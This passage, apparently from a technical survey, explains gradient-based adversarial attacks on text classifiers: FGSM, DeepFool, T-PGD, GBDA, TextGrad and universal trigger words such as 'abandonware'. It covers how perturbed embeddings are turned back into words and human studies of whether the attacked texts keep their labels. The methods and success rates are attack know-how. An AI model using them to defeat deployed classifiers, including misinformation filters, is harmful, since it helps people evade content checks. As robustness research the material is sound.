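Changing only a few words can still change a text's meaning substantially. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) searched for the fewest word replacements and deletions that would fool misinformation classifiers. They succeeded on 97% of texts, and about 36% of the successful attacks replaced a single word. In a sample checked by human raters, only 7% of the altered texts kept their meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample came from one fact-checking dataset, and nearly all of its texts had been altered to fool a classifier trained to resist attacks, so other altered texts might have kept their meaning more often.

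*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports the reverse for its own attack, which often changes more of a text than rival attacks, but more subtly. One rival attack replaced "Wednesday" with "Thursday" in a news item. This changes only one word, and the two words probably have very similar embeddings, but the item now gives the wrong day.

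## Turning a perturbed embedding back into words

The vectors that FGSM, PGD and DeepFool produce usually do not match any token's embedding, so an attacker who has to submit text must choose a token for each vector. The simplest method is rounding, which picks the token with the nearest embedding. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a proposal for evaluating attacks on language systems, cites this mismatch as the reason FGSM and DeepFool cannot be applied directly to text.

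### Why rounding can undo a successful attack

Rounding maps each point in embedding space to the nearest token, so every token has a region around it in which all points round back to that token. The classifier's decision boundary can pass through this region. If a perturbation crosses the boundary but stays inside the region, it changes the label of the embedding, but rounding then restores the original word and the original label.

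Both of the earlier attacks on "good" in the small classifier fail in this way.

| Attack | Perturbed embedding | Margin | Distance to "good" | Distance to "decent" | Distance to "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, step 0.75 | (0.25, 0.25) | −0.25 | 1.06 | 1.26 | 1.35 |
| DeepFool | (0.4, 0.2) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.44 |

Both points round to "good", whose margin is 5. The attacker can go further in DeepFool's direction, where the embedding crosses the boundary at length 1. By the inequality of Asghar and colleagues, however, it stays closer to "good" than to "bad" up to a length of

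(½ · 2.41) / 0.98 = 1.23,

where 2.41 is the distance from "good" to "bad" and 0.98 is the cosine between that direction and DeepFool's. Beyond 1.23 the nearest word is "bad", which makes "unfavourable" the correct label, as with HotFlip's swap. No length in this direction gives "decent". FGSM runs into the same problem, since its step must exceed 0.71 to change the label but 0.85 to change the word.

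The result also depends on the measure of closeness, since some attacks round to the token with the highest cosine similarity instead of the smallest distance. FGSM moves "good" straight towards the origin, so its point has a similarity of 1 with "good" and still rounds back to it. DeepFool's point has a similarity of 0.95 with "good" and 0.98 with "decent", so it now rounds to "decent". The margin of "decent" is 4.1, so the label stays "favourable".

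In a long text, each word may move only a tiny distance. Suppose DeepFool finds a perturbation of length 1 for a 239-word review, spread evenly over the words, so that each word moves by 0.065. If each word's nearest neighbour is 5.8 away, the average in the 300-dimensional GloVe-Wiki table, a word has to move 2.9 towards that neighbour before rounding changes it. Rounding therefore gives back the original review. To change the words, the perturbation would have to be about 45 times as long, even if every word moved straight towards its nearest neighbour.

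### Matching signs instead of rounding

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided rounding by never computing a perturbed embedding. They pointed out that only finitely many embeddings are legitimate, and used the gradient to choose among them. Their method takes the gradient J_i of the predicted class's output with respect to the embedding x_i of word i. (The letter stands for the Jacobian, the table of all derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs.) It then searches the dictionary for the word z that minimizes

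‖sign(x_i − z) − sign(J_i)‖.

The difference x_i − z points from the new word's embedding, z, to the old word's, x_i. If its signs agree with those of the gradient, replacing the old word with the new one should lower the score of the predicted class. The attack replaces the word, runs the classifier, and moves on to another word until the label changes.

In the small classifier, both components of the margin's gradient are positive. "Good" minus "bad" is (1.8, 1.6), which matches the gradient's signs in both coordinates. "Good" minus "decent" is (−0.5, 0.6), which matches in only one, so the rule chooses "bad".

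Papernot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that classified film reviews, with a 10,000-word dictionary and 128-dimensional embeddings. They changed the LSTM's label for each of 2,000 training reviews by replacing an average of 9.18 words per review, where the average review had 71.06 words. In one short negative review, replacing the first word, "I", with "Excellent" was enough to change the label.

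The 100% success rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the procedure can replace any number of words, with new words at any distance from the old ones, and stops only when the label changes. It also ran on the classifier's training reviews. The classifier labelled all of those correctly but only 78.21% of the test reviews, so it had overfitted, and an overfitted classifier may be easier to fool.

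Matching signs also uses the gradient rather crudely. If the signs of word differences were random, the best of 10,000 words would agree with the gradient in about 86 of the 128 coordinates, against 64 for a typical word. The rule ignores how far the embedding moves in each coordinate when the word is replaced, which HotFlip's estimate includes with about the same amount of computation.

### Rounding to the nearest word

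Gong and colleagues computed perturbed embeddings and then rounded them to tokens in a GloVe table. The table holds about 2.2 million tokens, and searching it exactly for every word would have been too slow, so they used an approximate search. A table this large contains many strange strings, and in one film review "cliché" became "TahitiNut".

They measured accuracy on the perturbed embeddings and again on the text after rounding. They used IMDB film reviews and Reuters news reports, the latter sorted into two topics (Reuters-2) or five (Reuters-5). Accuracy on unaltered texts was 87.9% for IMDB, 98.5% for Reuters-2 and 87.0% for Reuters-5. Each cell below gives the accuracy before and after rounding for some of their settings.

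| Attack and ε | IMDB | Reuters-2 | Reuters-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 0.25 | 12.1% → 67.7% | 1.5% → 96.8% | 11.3% → 84.6% |
| FGSM, 0.30 | 12.1% → 40.7% | 1.5% → 91.1% | 11.3% → 79.5% |
| FGSM, 0.40 | 12.1% → 13.3% | 1.5% → 65.0% | 11.3% → 58.8% |
| FGM, 15 | 68.9% → 85.4% | 77.5% → 79.9% | 59.2% → 79.8% |
| FGM, 100 | 59.3% → 79.6% | 63.5% → 65.2% | 40.0% → 51.1% |
| DeepFool, 20 | 55.7% → 83.0% | 44.2% → 67.7% | 11.6% → 40.3% |
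| DeepFool, 50 | 54.5% → 64.2% | 44.2% → 47.2% | 11.6% → 14.0% |

The classifier's accuracy under FGSM before rounding is the same at every step size. On the two tasks with two classes, it equals exactly 100% minus the accuracy on unaltered texts, as expected if FGSM reversed every label, including those that were already wrong. Accuracy falls from 87.87% to 12.13% on IMDB and from 98.54% to 1.46% on Reuters-2. The attack on the embeddings had therefore succeeded completely at the smallest step, and any higher accuracy after rounding is due to the rounding. At a step of 0.25, rounding undid nearly the whole attack on Reuters-2 and most of it on IMDB. At 0.40, it undid almost none of the attack on IMDB.

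A small change in step size can matter this much because the word changes only when the perturbed embedding passes the halfway point to a neighbour. In 300 dimensions, a sign step of 0.25 has a length of up to 4.3, and a step of 0.40 has a length of up to 6.9. If a neighbour is 5.8 away, for example, the embedding must move more than 2.9 towards it. At full length, the shorter step does this only if its cosine with the neighbour's direction exceeds 0.67, while the longer step needs a cosine above 0.42.

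The results for FGM are more mixed. On Reuters-2, rounding raised accuracy by only about two points at all four settings, so nearly every label that FGM had changed stayed changed. Because this version of FGM scales the raw gradient, it may move some texts so little that the attack fails even before rounding, and others far enough to change words. But on IMDB, rounding raised accuracy by 17 to 20 points, so this can't be the whole explanation.

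For DeepFool, ε is the overshoot. Gong and colleagues chose factors of 20 to 50 because they regard rounding as a strong denoising step that removes subtle changes. In the small classifier, a factor of 1.23 is enough to change the word, but a review whose perturbation spreads over hundreds of words can need a factor in the tens, as the figure of 45 above suggests. Raising the factor from 20 to 50 lowered accuracy after rounding from 83.0% to 64.2% on IMDB and from 40.3% to 14.0% on Reuters-5.

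The classifier's accuracy under DeepFool before rounding is harder to explain. The method is supposed to continue until the label changes, and on Reuters-5 it changed nearly every label. But it left accuracy near 55% on IMDB, even with an overshoot of 50, and at 44% on Reuters-2. The likely cause is the classifier's output function. For the two-class tasks, Gong and colleagues ran DeepFool on separate models whose output passes through tanh, which flattens out near −1 and 1, so a confident prediction has a gradient close to zero. DeepFool divides by the square of the gradient's length, so its first step can land far outside the region where the linear approximation holds. If this is the cause, the IMDB figures understate what DeepFool could do and don't allow a fair comparison with FGSM.

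Both combinations became standard opponents for later attacks. *TextBugger* (2018), for example, used FGSM with nearest-word rounding and DeepFool with nearest-word rounding as baselines.

Rounding is more likely to produce a new word if the perturbation points towards one. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) uses this idea to train classifiers. It starts with an FGM step for each token, finds the neighbouring word whose direction best fits the step, and keeps only the part of the step in that direction. It then sets all but the largest perturbations in the text to zero. In the small classifier, the same projection would shorten DeepFool's step from 1 to 0.98 and point it straight towards "bad". That is still short of the halfway point at 1.20, so the result would still round to "good".

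### Decoding with a masked language model

Rounding chooses each word without considering the sentence around it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, used a language model to choose the words instead. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, and its final layer for this task, the masked-language-model head, turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Earlier research had found that this head can also recover a text from the vectors inside the network, its hidden states, even after BERT has been fine-tuned as a classifier.

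T-PGD perturbs the embeddings, passes them through several layers of BERT, and decodes the resulting hidden states into words. The gradients come from the attacker's own BERT classifier, so the classifier under attack, or victim, only has to return labels.

```
Input: text x with correct label y, victim classifier

Hide one random word of x behind a mask
Repeat up to MaxIter times:
    e = embeddings of x
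    δ = small random perturbation
    Repeat up to MaxStep times:
        e = e + δ
        h = hidden states at layer m of the attacker's BERT
        x' = the highest-scoring token at each position of h
        if x' is new and more similar to the original
           than every earlier candidate:
            submit x' to the victim
            if the label changes, the similarity exceeds a threshold
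               and no word has become its antonym:
                stop and return x'
        g = gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α · g / ‖g‖, kept within length ε
```

A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns each sentence into a single vector, and similarity is measured by comparing these vectors. If a candidate fails, the search continues from the perturbed embeddings rather than from the embeddings of the decoded words, so steps that are too small to change any word can add up until a word changes. As printed, the algorithm adds δ to embeddings that have already moved, so ε limits each move but not the total distance from the original text, which is what the budget in PGD limits.

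Decoding from a later layer gives texts that are more similar to the original but fool the victim model less often. Yuan and colleagues chose layer 10 for the film-review sentences of SST-2 and layer 7 for AG's News.

The loss has two parts, L = L₁ + βL₂. L₁ is the classifier's usual loss, and L₂ measures how badly the head reconstructs the original text. The weight β is negative, so raising L means fooling the classifier while keeping the text easy to reconstruct. Yuan and colleagues tested the attack without L₂, and also tested replacing the gradient-based perturbations with random noise of the same mean and variance. The table gives success rates on the SST-2 texts that the victim had labelled correctly.

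| Victim | T-PGD | Random perturbations | No reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 97.0% | 47.5% | 100% |
| RoBERTa | 94.8% | 56.6% | 100% |
| ALBERT | 93.6% | 51.4% | 100% |
| XLNet | 97.3% | 49.9% | 99.4% |

The gradient roughly doubles the success rate, but random noise alone already fools the victims on about half of the texts. In Gao and Oates's experiment, random vectors did no harm to BERT. The results probably differ because T-PGD decodes the perturbed embeddings into words. The head fills in the hidden word and may replace others, so even noise produces many slightly different sentences, and the attack needs only one that works. Part of T-PGD's success therefore comes from trying many plausible sentences rather than from following the gradient.

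Removing the reconstruction loss raised the success rate against BERT by three percentage points, to 100%, but lowered the mean similarity to the original texts from 0.92 to 0.79. Perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns lower probability to a text, rose by 876 over the original texts without the loss, compared with 344 with it.

The many candidates also increase the number of queries. Against XLNet, T-PGD needed 211 queries per text, compared with 67 for BERT-Attack, a word-replacement attack with the same success rate. Limiting T-PGD to 500 steps reduced this to 90 queries but lowered its success rate to 89.3%.

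A decoder can make it unclear what counts as a successful attack. Sooksatra and colleagues count an attack as successful if the classifier gives the original label to their decoder's rewriting of a text but a different label to the decoder's output from the perturbed vector. They therefore measure the attack against the rewriting rather than the original text.

### Optimizing the probabilities of tokens

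Another approach is to search over token probabilities, so that no embedding needs to be rounded to a token at the end. GBDA, the attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, gives every position a probability for each token in the vocabulary and adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent. The classifier receives the weighted average of the token embeddings, Σ_j p_j e_j, which is differentiable in the probabilities. The attacker then produces a text by sampling a token at each position from these probabilities.

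In the small classifier, DeepFool's point (0.4, 0.2) is a mixture of 34% "good", 26% "decent" and 40% "bad". Rounding always turns this point back into "good", but drawing a word from the mixture gives "bad" 40% of the time. Even a token with a 10% probability at some position will almost certainly appear in 100 draws, so the attacker can find an effective word that rounding would never reach.

A mixture is still not a token, and a classifier may treat the average of two embeddings quite differently from either of them. GBDA reduces this gap with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise before computing the probabilities:

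p_j = exp((θ_j + n_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp((θ_k + n_k)/τ).

Here θ_j is the number the attack adjusts for token j, n_j is noise drawn anew on each run from a Gumbel distribution, and τ is the temperature. At a low temperature, one entry is close to 1 and the others are close to 0. The classifier then receives something close to a real token on every run, but the noise can change which token it is.

θ starts at 12 or 15 for the original token and 0 for all others. With BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. GBDA then takes 100 steps, averaging over ten noisy samples at each step. Its loss combines the classifier's margin with a penalty for improbable text and another for departing from the original meaning. Finally, it draws up to 100 texts and stops at the first that changes the label. The attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on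 AG's News and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB.

The tokenizer may split the finished text into different tokens from the ones drawn. For example, GBDA might draw "jui" and "cy", which form "juicy", and the tokenizer might then split "juicy" into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens. The accuracies above account for this because they come from retokenized texts.

GBDA also requires a lot of computation. Attacking a 239-token review involves about 7.3 million adjustable parameters, even though a successful attack may change only a few words. *SPARTA* (2025), which attacks models that find objects in images from written descriptions, used GBDA as a baseline, and searching for suitable settings took about 31 hours on 24 GPUs.

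*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) reduces the size of the problem by first having a masked language model propose up to 50 replacements for each position. The attack then uses PGD to adjust the probability of changing each position and the probability of choosing each replacement there. For the same review, this means adjusting about 12,000 probabilities. The attack caps the expected number of changes at 25% of the words.

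The projection in this version of PGD turns the numbers back into valid probabilities. It subtracts the same amount from each number and clips the results to between 0 and 1, choosing the amount so that the clipped values add up to 1. For example, subtracting 0.15 from (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) and clipping gives (0.75, 0.25, 0).

At every step, TextGrad draws 20 actual texts from the current probabilities, computes the gradient at each, and averages the results, so the classifier never receives a mixture. At the end, TextGrad draws 20 texts and keeps the most fluent of those that change the label. If none does, it restarts, up to ten times. The table gives success rates against BERT. The task in MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

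| Task | HotFlip | GBDA | TextGrad | TextGrad, no restarts | TextGrad, no restarts or sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.1% | 85.7% | 93.5% | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| MNLI | 54.4% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 91.9% | 85.4% |
| QNLI | 48.1% | 63.5% | 70.5% | 65.3% | 55.1% |
| AG's News | 49.3% | 70.3% | 74.5% | 68.9% | 54.2% |

Without the sampling step, TextGrad loses 6 to 15 points and falls behind GBDA on all four tasks. Computing gradients at real texts therefore seems to matter a good deal, and more than restarting.

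The comparison with GBDA is less reliable. On AG's News, GBDA's own figures imply a success rate of 97%, but Hou and colleagues measured 70%. They set the penalty for changing the meaning to the top of its recommended range, because lower values gave very poor texts. GBDA also has no fixed limit on the number of changed words, so its success rate means little unless the penalties are reported with it.

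### Concentrating the change on a few words

Since rounding erases small moves, an attack can also try to make a few large ones. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, minimize

−L + α(‖r₁‖₂ + … + ‖r_T‖₂),

where L is the classifier's loss and r_i is the perturbation of token i. The sum of lengths favours perturbations that are zero for most tokens, which is what "block-sparse" means.

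In the earlier text, the two tokens have gradients of length 0.4 and 0.3. The shortest perturbation in the L2 norm that raises the loss by an estimated 0.5 moves the tokens by 0.8 and 0.6, a total of 1.4. Moving only the first token, by 1.25, has the same estimated effect. The new penalty is therefore lower for the single move, although its L2 norm is 1.25 instead of 1. The single long move is also more likely to reach another word.

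The attack takes a gradient step on all embeddings and rounds each to the token with the highest cosine similarity. The search continues from the rounded sentence if it is new, and from the unrounded embeddings otherwise. Without this rule, a step too small to change any word would round back to the same sentence and give the same gradient, so the search would get stuck. The weight α starts high, to keep the number of changed words low, and falls only if the attack fails.

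Against classifiers built on GPT-2, the attack by Sadrizadeh and colleagues lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 0.4% on AG's News and from 97.8% to 1.8% on Yelp reviews, while GBDA lowered it to 6.6% and 2.9%. But GBDA's texts were more similar to the originals, scoring 0.90 against 0.87 for news and 0.94 against 0.87 for Yelp, so the other attack may have lowered accuracy further partly by allowing larger changes in meaning.

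Rounding at every step is easier if the attacker inserts new words instead of replacing old ones, because an inserted word does not have to stay close to an original. *Universal Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, by Behjati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, searched for words that would fool a classifier when placed in front of any text. The search began with random words, took large gradient steps on their embeddings, and rounded to the nearest words by cosine similarity after each step. Putting the single word "abandonware" in front of every news item lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 93.4% to 49.7%. Three inserted words lowered it to 25.4%, about what a classifier would get by assigning every item to the same one of the four classes.

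One word lowered accuracy much less when it was at the end of the text (88.7%) or when the model was a bidirectional LSTM (89.1%). Three words at the beginning still lowered the bidirectional LSTM's accuracy to 28.5%.

### When no token is close enough

Rounding during the search does not always work. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized an embedding that changed a language model's behaviour, but the attack failed when they replaced the embedding with its nearest token. The distance between the embedding and that token (the projection error) was usually larger than the distance the embedding could move before the attack failed (the tolerance). Adding noise during the optimization, rounding at regular intervals and measuring distance in other ways did not close the gap.

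The same comparison explains the failures in the small classifier. FGSM's point has a margin of −0.25, and the margin changes by at most 5 per unit of distance, so the tolerance is 0.05, well below the projection error of 1.06. DeepFool's point lies on the boundary and has no tolerance. The usual overshoot raises the tolerance to 0.02, but the projection error is about 1. Minimizing the perturbation leaves the point close to the boundary, where rounding can most easily undo the attack.

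An attack can succeed even when the projection error exceeds the tolerance, because the nearest token may lie in a direction that helps the attack. For a perturbation of length 1.5 in DeepFool's direction, the tolerance is 0.5 and the distance to "bad" is 0.98, yet the label stays changed after rounding. Success also depends on the vocabulary. Behjati and colleagues could round at every step because words such as "abandonware" push a news classifier strongly towards one topic. If no token has the effect of the optimized embedding, a better rounding rule cannot reproduce that effect.

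## Whether the rewritten text still deserves its original label

When an attack produces a real text that changes the classifier's label, this does not necessarily mean the classifier made a mistake. An adversarial text is valid only if readers would still give it the original label. Attack success, similarity and fluency can all be high without validity. For example, changing "dessert was good" to "dessert was bad" changes the classifier's label, keeps two of the three words and produces a normal sentence, but readers would change their label too.

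Slight noise does not change the correct label of a photograph, but *Elephant in the Room* points out that adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a review. Preserving the meaning does not always preserve the label, either. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* gives the example of a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. Conversely, putting the wrong day in a news item changes its meaning but leaves its topic label correct.

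### Did the classifier err, or did the text change?

Papernot and colleagues changed the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" into one that begins "Excellent wouldn't rent this one". The new first word makes the sentence ungrammatical, but the reviewer still refuses to rent the film for a dollar, so the review is still negative and the classifier erred. The text is valid but not natural, and they leave grammar and meaning to future work. However, their attack replaced an average of about nine words in a 71-word review, and nine words of praise might leave a reader unsure what the reviewer thought.

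Gong and colleagues print more varied examples. In one film review, FGM changed only the rating at the end, from 4/10 to 7/10. The IMDB dataset labels reviews by such ratings, with 4 or less as negative and 7 or more as positive, so the attack changed the fact that decides the label. Gong and colleagues do not say which of their label numbers means "positive". If the classifier moved from negative to positive, it followed the new rating, as many readers would, but if it moved the other way, it had misclassified the original review.

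FGSM changed a remark that an old horror film "still gives you an eerie feeling" to "not gives you considered unnerving feeling". Calling a horror film eerie is praise, so the change removes the praise. The next sentence, about the lack of great actors, now reads like a second complaint. Here too, the classifier may well have been right to change its label.

DeepFool's replacement of "cliché" with "TahitiNut" comes closer to a valid attack. "Cliché" describes the book, and the reviewer turns to the film only afterwards, so the verdict on the film presumably doesn't change. But any reader would notice the odd word.

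Sometimes neither the original label nor a new one fits. In a news report about vermin eating China's grain stocks, FGM changed "grain" to "carrying" in the headline and to "gas" in the text. This removed the strongest reason to label the report "grain", but the report doesn't fit any of the other four topics either.

Gong and colleagues measured quality by Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance that the embeddings of one text's words must travel to become those of the other. They did not ask readers whether the rewritten texts still deserved their labels. Among their nine printed examples, the change from 4/10 to 7/10 has the smallest distance, 0.0089, compared with 0.0317 for "TahitiNut", so the best score goes to an edit that reverses the reviewer's rating. The antonym problem recurs here because Word Mover's Distance relies on the same kind of embedding distance as the attack.

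### Six attacks at roughly equal accuracy

A weak attack changes little text and so looks harmless. *Elephant in the Room* therefore tuned six attacks to lower a classifier's accuracy to about the same level before comparing the texts. Three were Gong and colleagues' versions of FGSM (which the paper calls FGM), FGM (which it calls FGVM) and DeepFool, all with rounding to the nearest word. The fourth, TYC, rounds in the same way but replaces words one at a time. The others were HotFlip on whole words and TextFooler, a black-box attack that replaces words with near-synonyms.

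The classifiers were a convolutional network (CNN), a bidirectional LSTM, and the same LSTM with an attention layer that gives important words more weight. The texts were Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens, Yelp reviews of up to 200 tokens, and single sentences from film reviews. The table shows results for the LSTM with attention on the short Yelp reviews, where its original accuracy was 96.8%. BLEU scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how many words and short phrases two texts share. The averages include only texts that fooled the classifier.

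| Attack | BLEU, accuracy 92–95% | BLEU, accuracy 80–89% | BLEU, accuracy 72–78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 34.6 | 15.4 | 2.7 |
| FGM | 29.1 | 7.6 | 4.6 |
| DeepFool | 20.1 | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| TYC | 64.7 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| HotFlip | 92.6 | 85.6 | 80.0 |
| TextFooler | not reached | 92.6 | 88.5 |

At a BLEU score of 3, almost nothing of the original wording is left. A good paraphrase can also have a low score, but *Elephant in the Room* describes the output of FGSM and FGM as word salad. Scores were also low on longer reviews, where the three rounding attacks scored between 1.5 and 7.7 at the strongest setting. Against the CNN, FGM had a BLEU score of 89.0 when accuracy had fallen by only a point, but the score dropped to 20.6 by the time accuracy had fallen to 83%.

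Replacing all the words at once probably causes much of the damage. A sign step moves nearly every word equally far, so a step long enough to replace the decisive word replaces many others too. TYC rounds in the same way but can stop as soon as the label changes, and it kept far more of the original text.

Automatic measures of fluency were not reliable enough to show whether the rewritten texts still deserved their original labels. A BERT model trained to classify sentences by acceptability gave FGM's incoherent text very high scores, so the researchers switched to probabilities from another language model, XLNet. By this second measure, DeepFool's texts for the LSTM without attention were slightly more fluent than the originals, even though their BLEU score was only 2.9.

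Human raters judged only the three best methods, TYC, HotFlip and TextFooler, so FGSM, FGM and DeepFool have no human scores. The raters saw 50 texts for each method at each of two accuracy levels and judged whether each text was a good paraphrase, how natural it was, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. On the short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler's paraphrases were acceptable, even though HotFlip had high BLEU scores. All three methods sacrificed some of the original sentiment to fool the classifier, and *Elephant in the Room* concludes that they in a way "cheat" by reversing the review.

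The researchers also gave the altered texts to a BERT classifier. TYC's texts fooled it most often and TextFooler's least. They suggest that TextFooler moves a text only just across one classifier's boundary. But if TYC more often reverses the sentiment, any good classifier should change its label, so some of the apparent transfer between models may be correct classification.

### What validity does to a success rate

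T-PGD, which decodes perturbed embeddings with a masked language model, preserved labels better than BERT-Attack in a human evaluation. Yuan and colleagues asked three judges to label a mix of 100 original film-review sentences, 100 altered by T-PGD and 100 altered by BERT-Attack. The judges chose the original label for 92% of the unaltered sentences, 68% of those altered by T-PGD and 48% of those altered by BERT-Attack.

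Multiplying the success rate by the share of original labels that readers recover gives a rough estimate of how often an attack produces a valid text. Readers also mislabel some original texts, so the last column shows this estimate divided by 0.92.

| Attack | Success against BERT | Original label recovered | Product | Corrected for readers' errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-PGD | 97.0% | 68% | 66% | 72% |
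| BERT-Attack | 90.4% | 48% | 43% | 47% |

The gap between the attacks grows from about seven points to 23 to 25 points. Each attack also loses a large part of its headline rate, and T-PGD loses about a quarter even after the correction.

The corrected figures may still be too high. They assume that readers never give the original label to a text that no longer deserves it. But if an attack makes a sentence unclear, readers have to guess, and with two labels they will guess the original one half the time. If all the invalid sentences were of this kind, readers' accuracy of 68% would mean that only 43% of T-PGD's sentences were valid, since

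0.43 × 92% + 0.57 × 50% ≈ 68%.

T-PGD would then produce a valid text in about 42% of cases instead of 72%. BERT-Attack's 48% is what pure guessing would give. Guessing is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the judges rated the grammar and fluency of the texts from both attacks at about 3.5 out of 5, against 4.63 for the originals.

T-PGD's similarity threshold and antonym filter do not catch every change of label. The filter stops "good" from becoming "bad", but a review's sentiment can change without antonyms. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Replacing "riveting" with "baffling" removes the praise, although the two words are not antonyms.

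### Larger tests with readers

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* argues that people asked whether an altered text is "similar" to the original may say yes because only a few words differ, even if the meaning has changed. Its raters therefore judged whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5, with 4 ("Agree") as the standard. TextFooler averaged 3.28, and GeneticAttack, which evolves combinations of synonyms, averaged 2.70.

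The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), asked 378 people to label more than 3,000 original and altered reviews of at most 50 words. Nine word-replacement attacks had produced the altered reviews, all of which had fooled a classifier. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered reviews and 88.8% of the originals. The paper's main figure, that people would put 28% of the altered reviews in a different class, therefore includes some ordinary disagreement, and the attacks account for about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

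Participants also said whether they thought a computer had altered each text. The table shows six of the nine attacks.

| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

A rewritten text can read naturally without keeping its original label. BAE's texts aroused less suspicion than TextFooler's, but readers recovered their original labels only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. BAE, CLARE and BERT-Attack all take replacements from a masked language model, which predicts words that fit the sentence whether or not they mean the same as the word they replace. For example, both "good" and "awful" fit "The food was ___".

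TextFooler's result is compatible with its score of 3.28 for meaning, because a replacement can spoil a sentence's meaning without changing its sentiment. The results for BERT-Attack are harder to reconcile, since readers recovered 71% of the original labels here and 48% in Yuan and colleagues' study. The studies used different texts and target models, so one study's figure can't be used to discount an attack's results everywhere.

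Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of altered words and validity, although more changes made texts more suspicious. Limiting the number of changed words therefore does not reliably preserve the label. They left out HotFlip because it did not work with recent BERT-based models, and none of the nine attacks they tested rounds a perturbed embedding to the nearest word. Their percentages therefore cannot replace the missing human scores for FGSM and DeepFool.

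### Do constraints solve the problem?

These failures may come from loose constraints, and a stricter attack might keep the label. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* tested this by tightening TextFooler. The adjusted version raises the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, and requires at least 0.98 between the vectors of the original and rewritten sentences. It also rejects swaps that introduce grammatical errors.

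| Texts | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Success, before | Success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The constraints worked, but the attack then failed on most inputs. The limit on word similarity reduced the success rate most, and without it, success on IMDB returned to 87.1%. Under the same constraints, GeneticAttack's better search raised success on the film-review sentences only from 10.6% to 12.0% and needed more than 100 times as many queries.

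These low rates probably understate how many valid attacks exist. A strict threshold excludes harmless swaps as well as harmful ones. In the small classifier, "decent" has a similarity of 0.87 to "good", so a threshold of 0.9 would exclude it. The standard also requires the text to keep the same meaning, while validity requires only that the original label still be correct.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, report a much better trade-off with an attack that does optimize embeddings. SemAttack first lists acceptable replacements for each word: typos, WordNet synonyms, and words whose BERT embeddings are close in the same context. It then uses gradient descent to find a small perturbation that changes the label, and rounds each perturbed embedding to the nearest word on that word's list. In the small classifier, a list containing only "good" and "decent" would rule out "bad",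 so the attack would fail.

On Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, SemAttack changed BERT's label in 97.6% of cases while replacing 4.3% of the words. In one example, the classifier was plainly wrong to move a complaint from the most negative rating to the most positive after "experienced sales rep" became "skilled sales rep". In a test with 50 original and 50 altered reviews, readers chose the right label for 95.6% of the originals and 93.9% of the altered ones.

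This is good evidence that restricted lists help, but the test was easy to pass. Readers chose between the true rating and the wrong one the attack was aiming for, which was usually at the far end of the scale. A review that now read as three stars instead of one would still have passed. The readers also saw texts from the targeted version of the attack, which succeeded less often (93.8%) and changed more words (10.2%), so the 97.6% and the 93.9% do not describe the same texts. Wang and colleagues show that an embedding attack can produce many valid texts if it may only round to suitable words, but not that nearly all of its successes would meet the stricter standard of unchanged meaning.

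More recent attacks still have this problem. BeamAttack, by Fazla and colleagues, rarely preserved the meaning. They suspect that the masked language model it uses for replacements caused many of the changed meanings, and that deleting words caused many of the nonsensical texts.

For this reason, *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses character edits instead of word replacement, citing a finding by Hou and colleagues that 56.5% of their own attacks changed the meaning. Readers can usually understand text despite a typo, as HotFlip's character experiment suggested. But changing one letter can also turn "not good" into "now good", so during training Abad Rocamora and colleagues reject edits that create a new English word. Character edits also look less natural. Dyrmishi and colleagues excluded them from their survey because people notice them easily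 and spelling checkers can often undo them.

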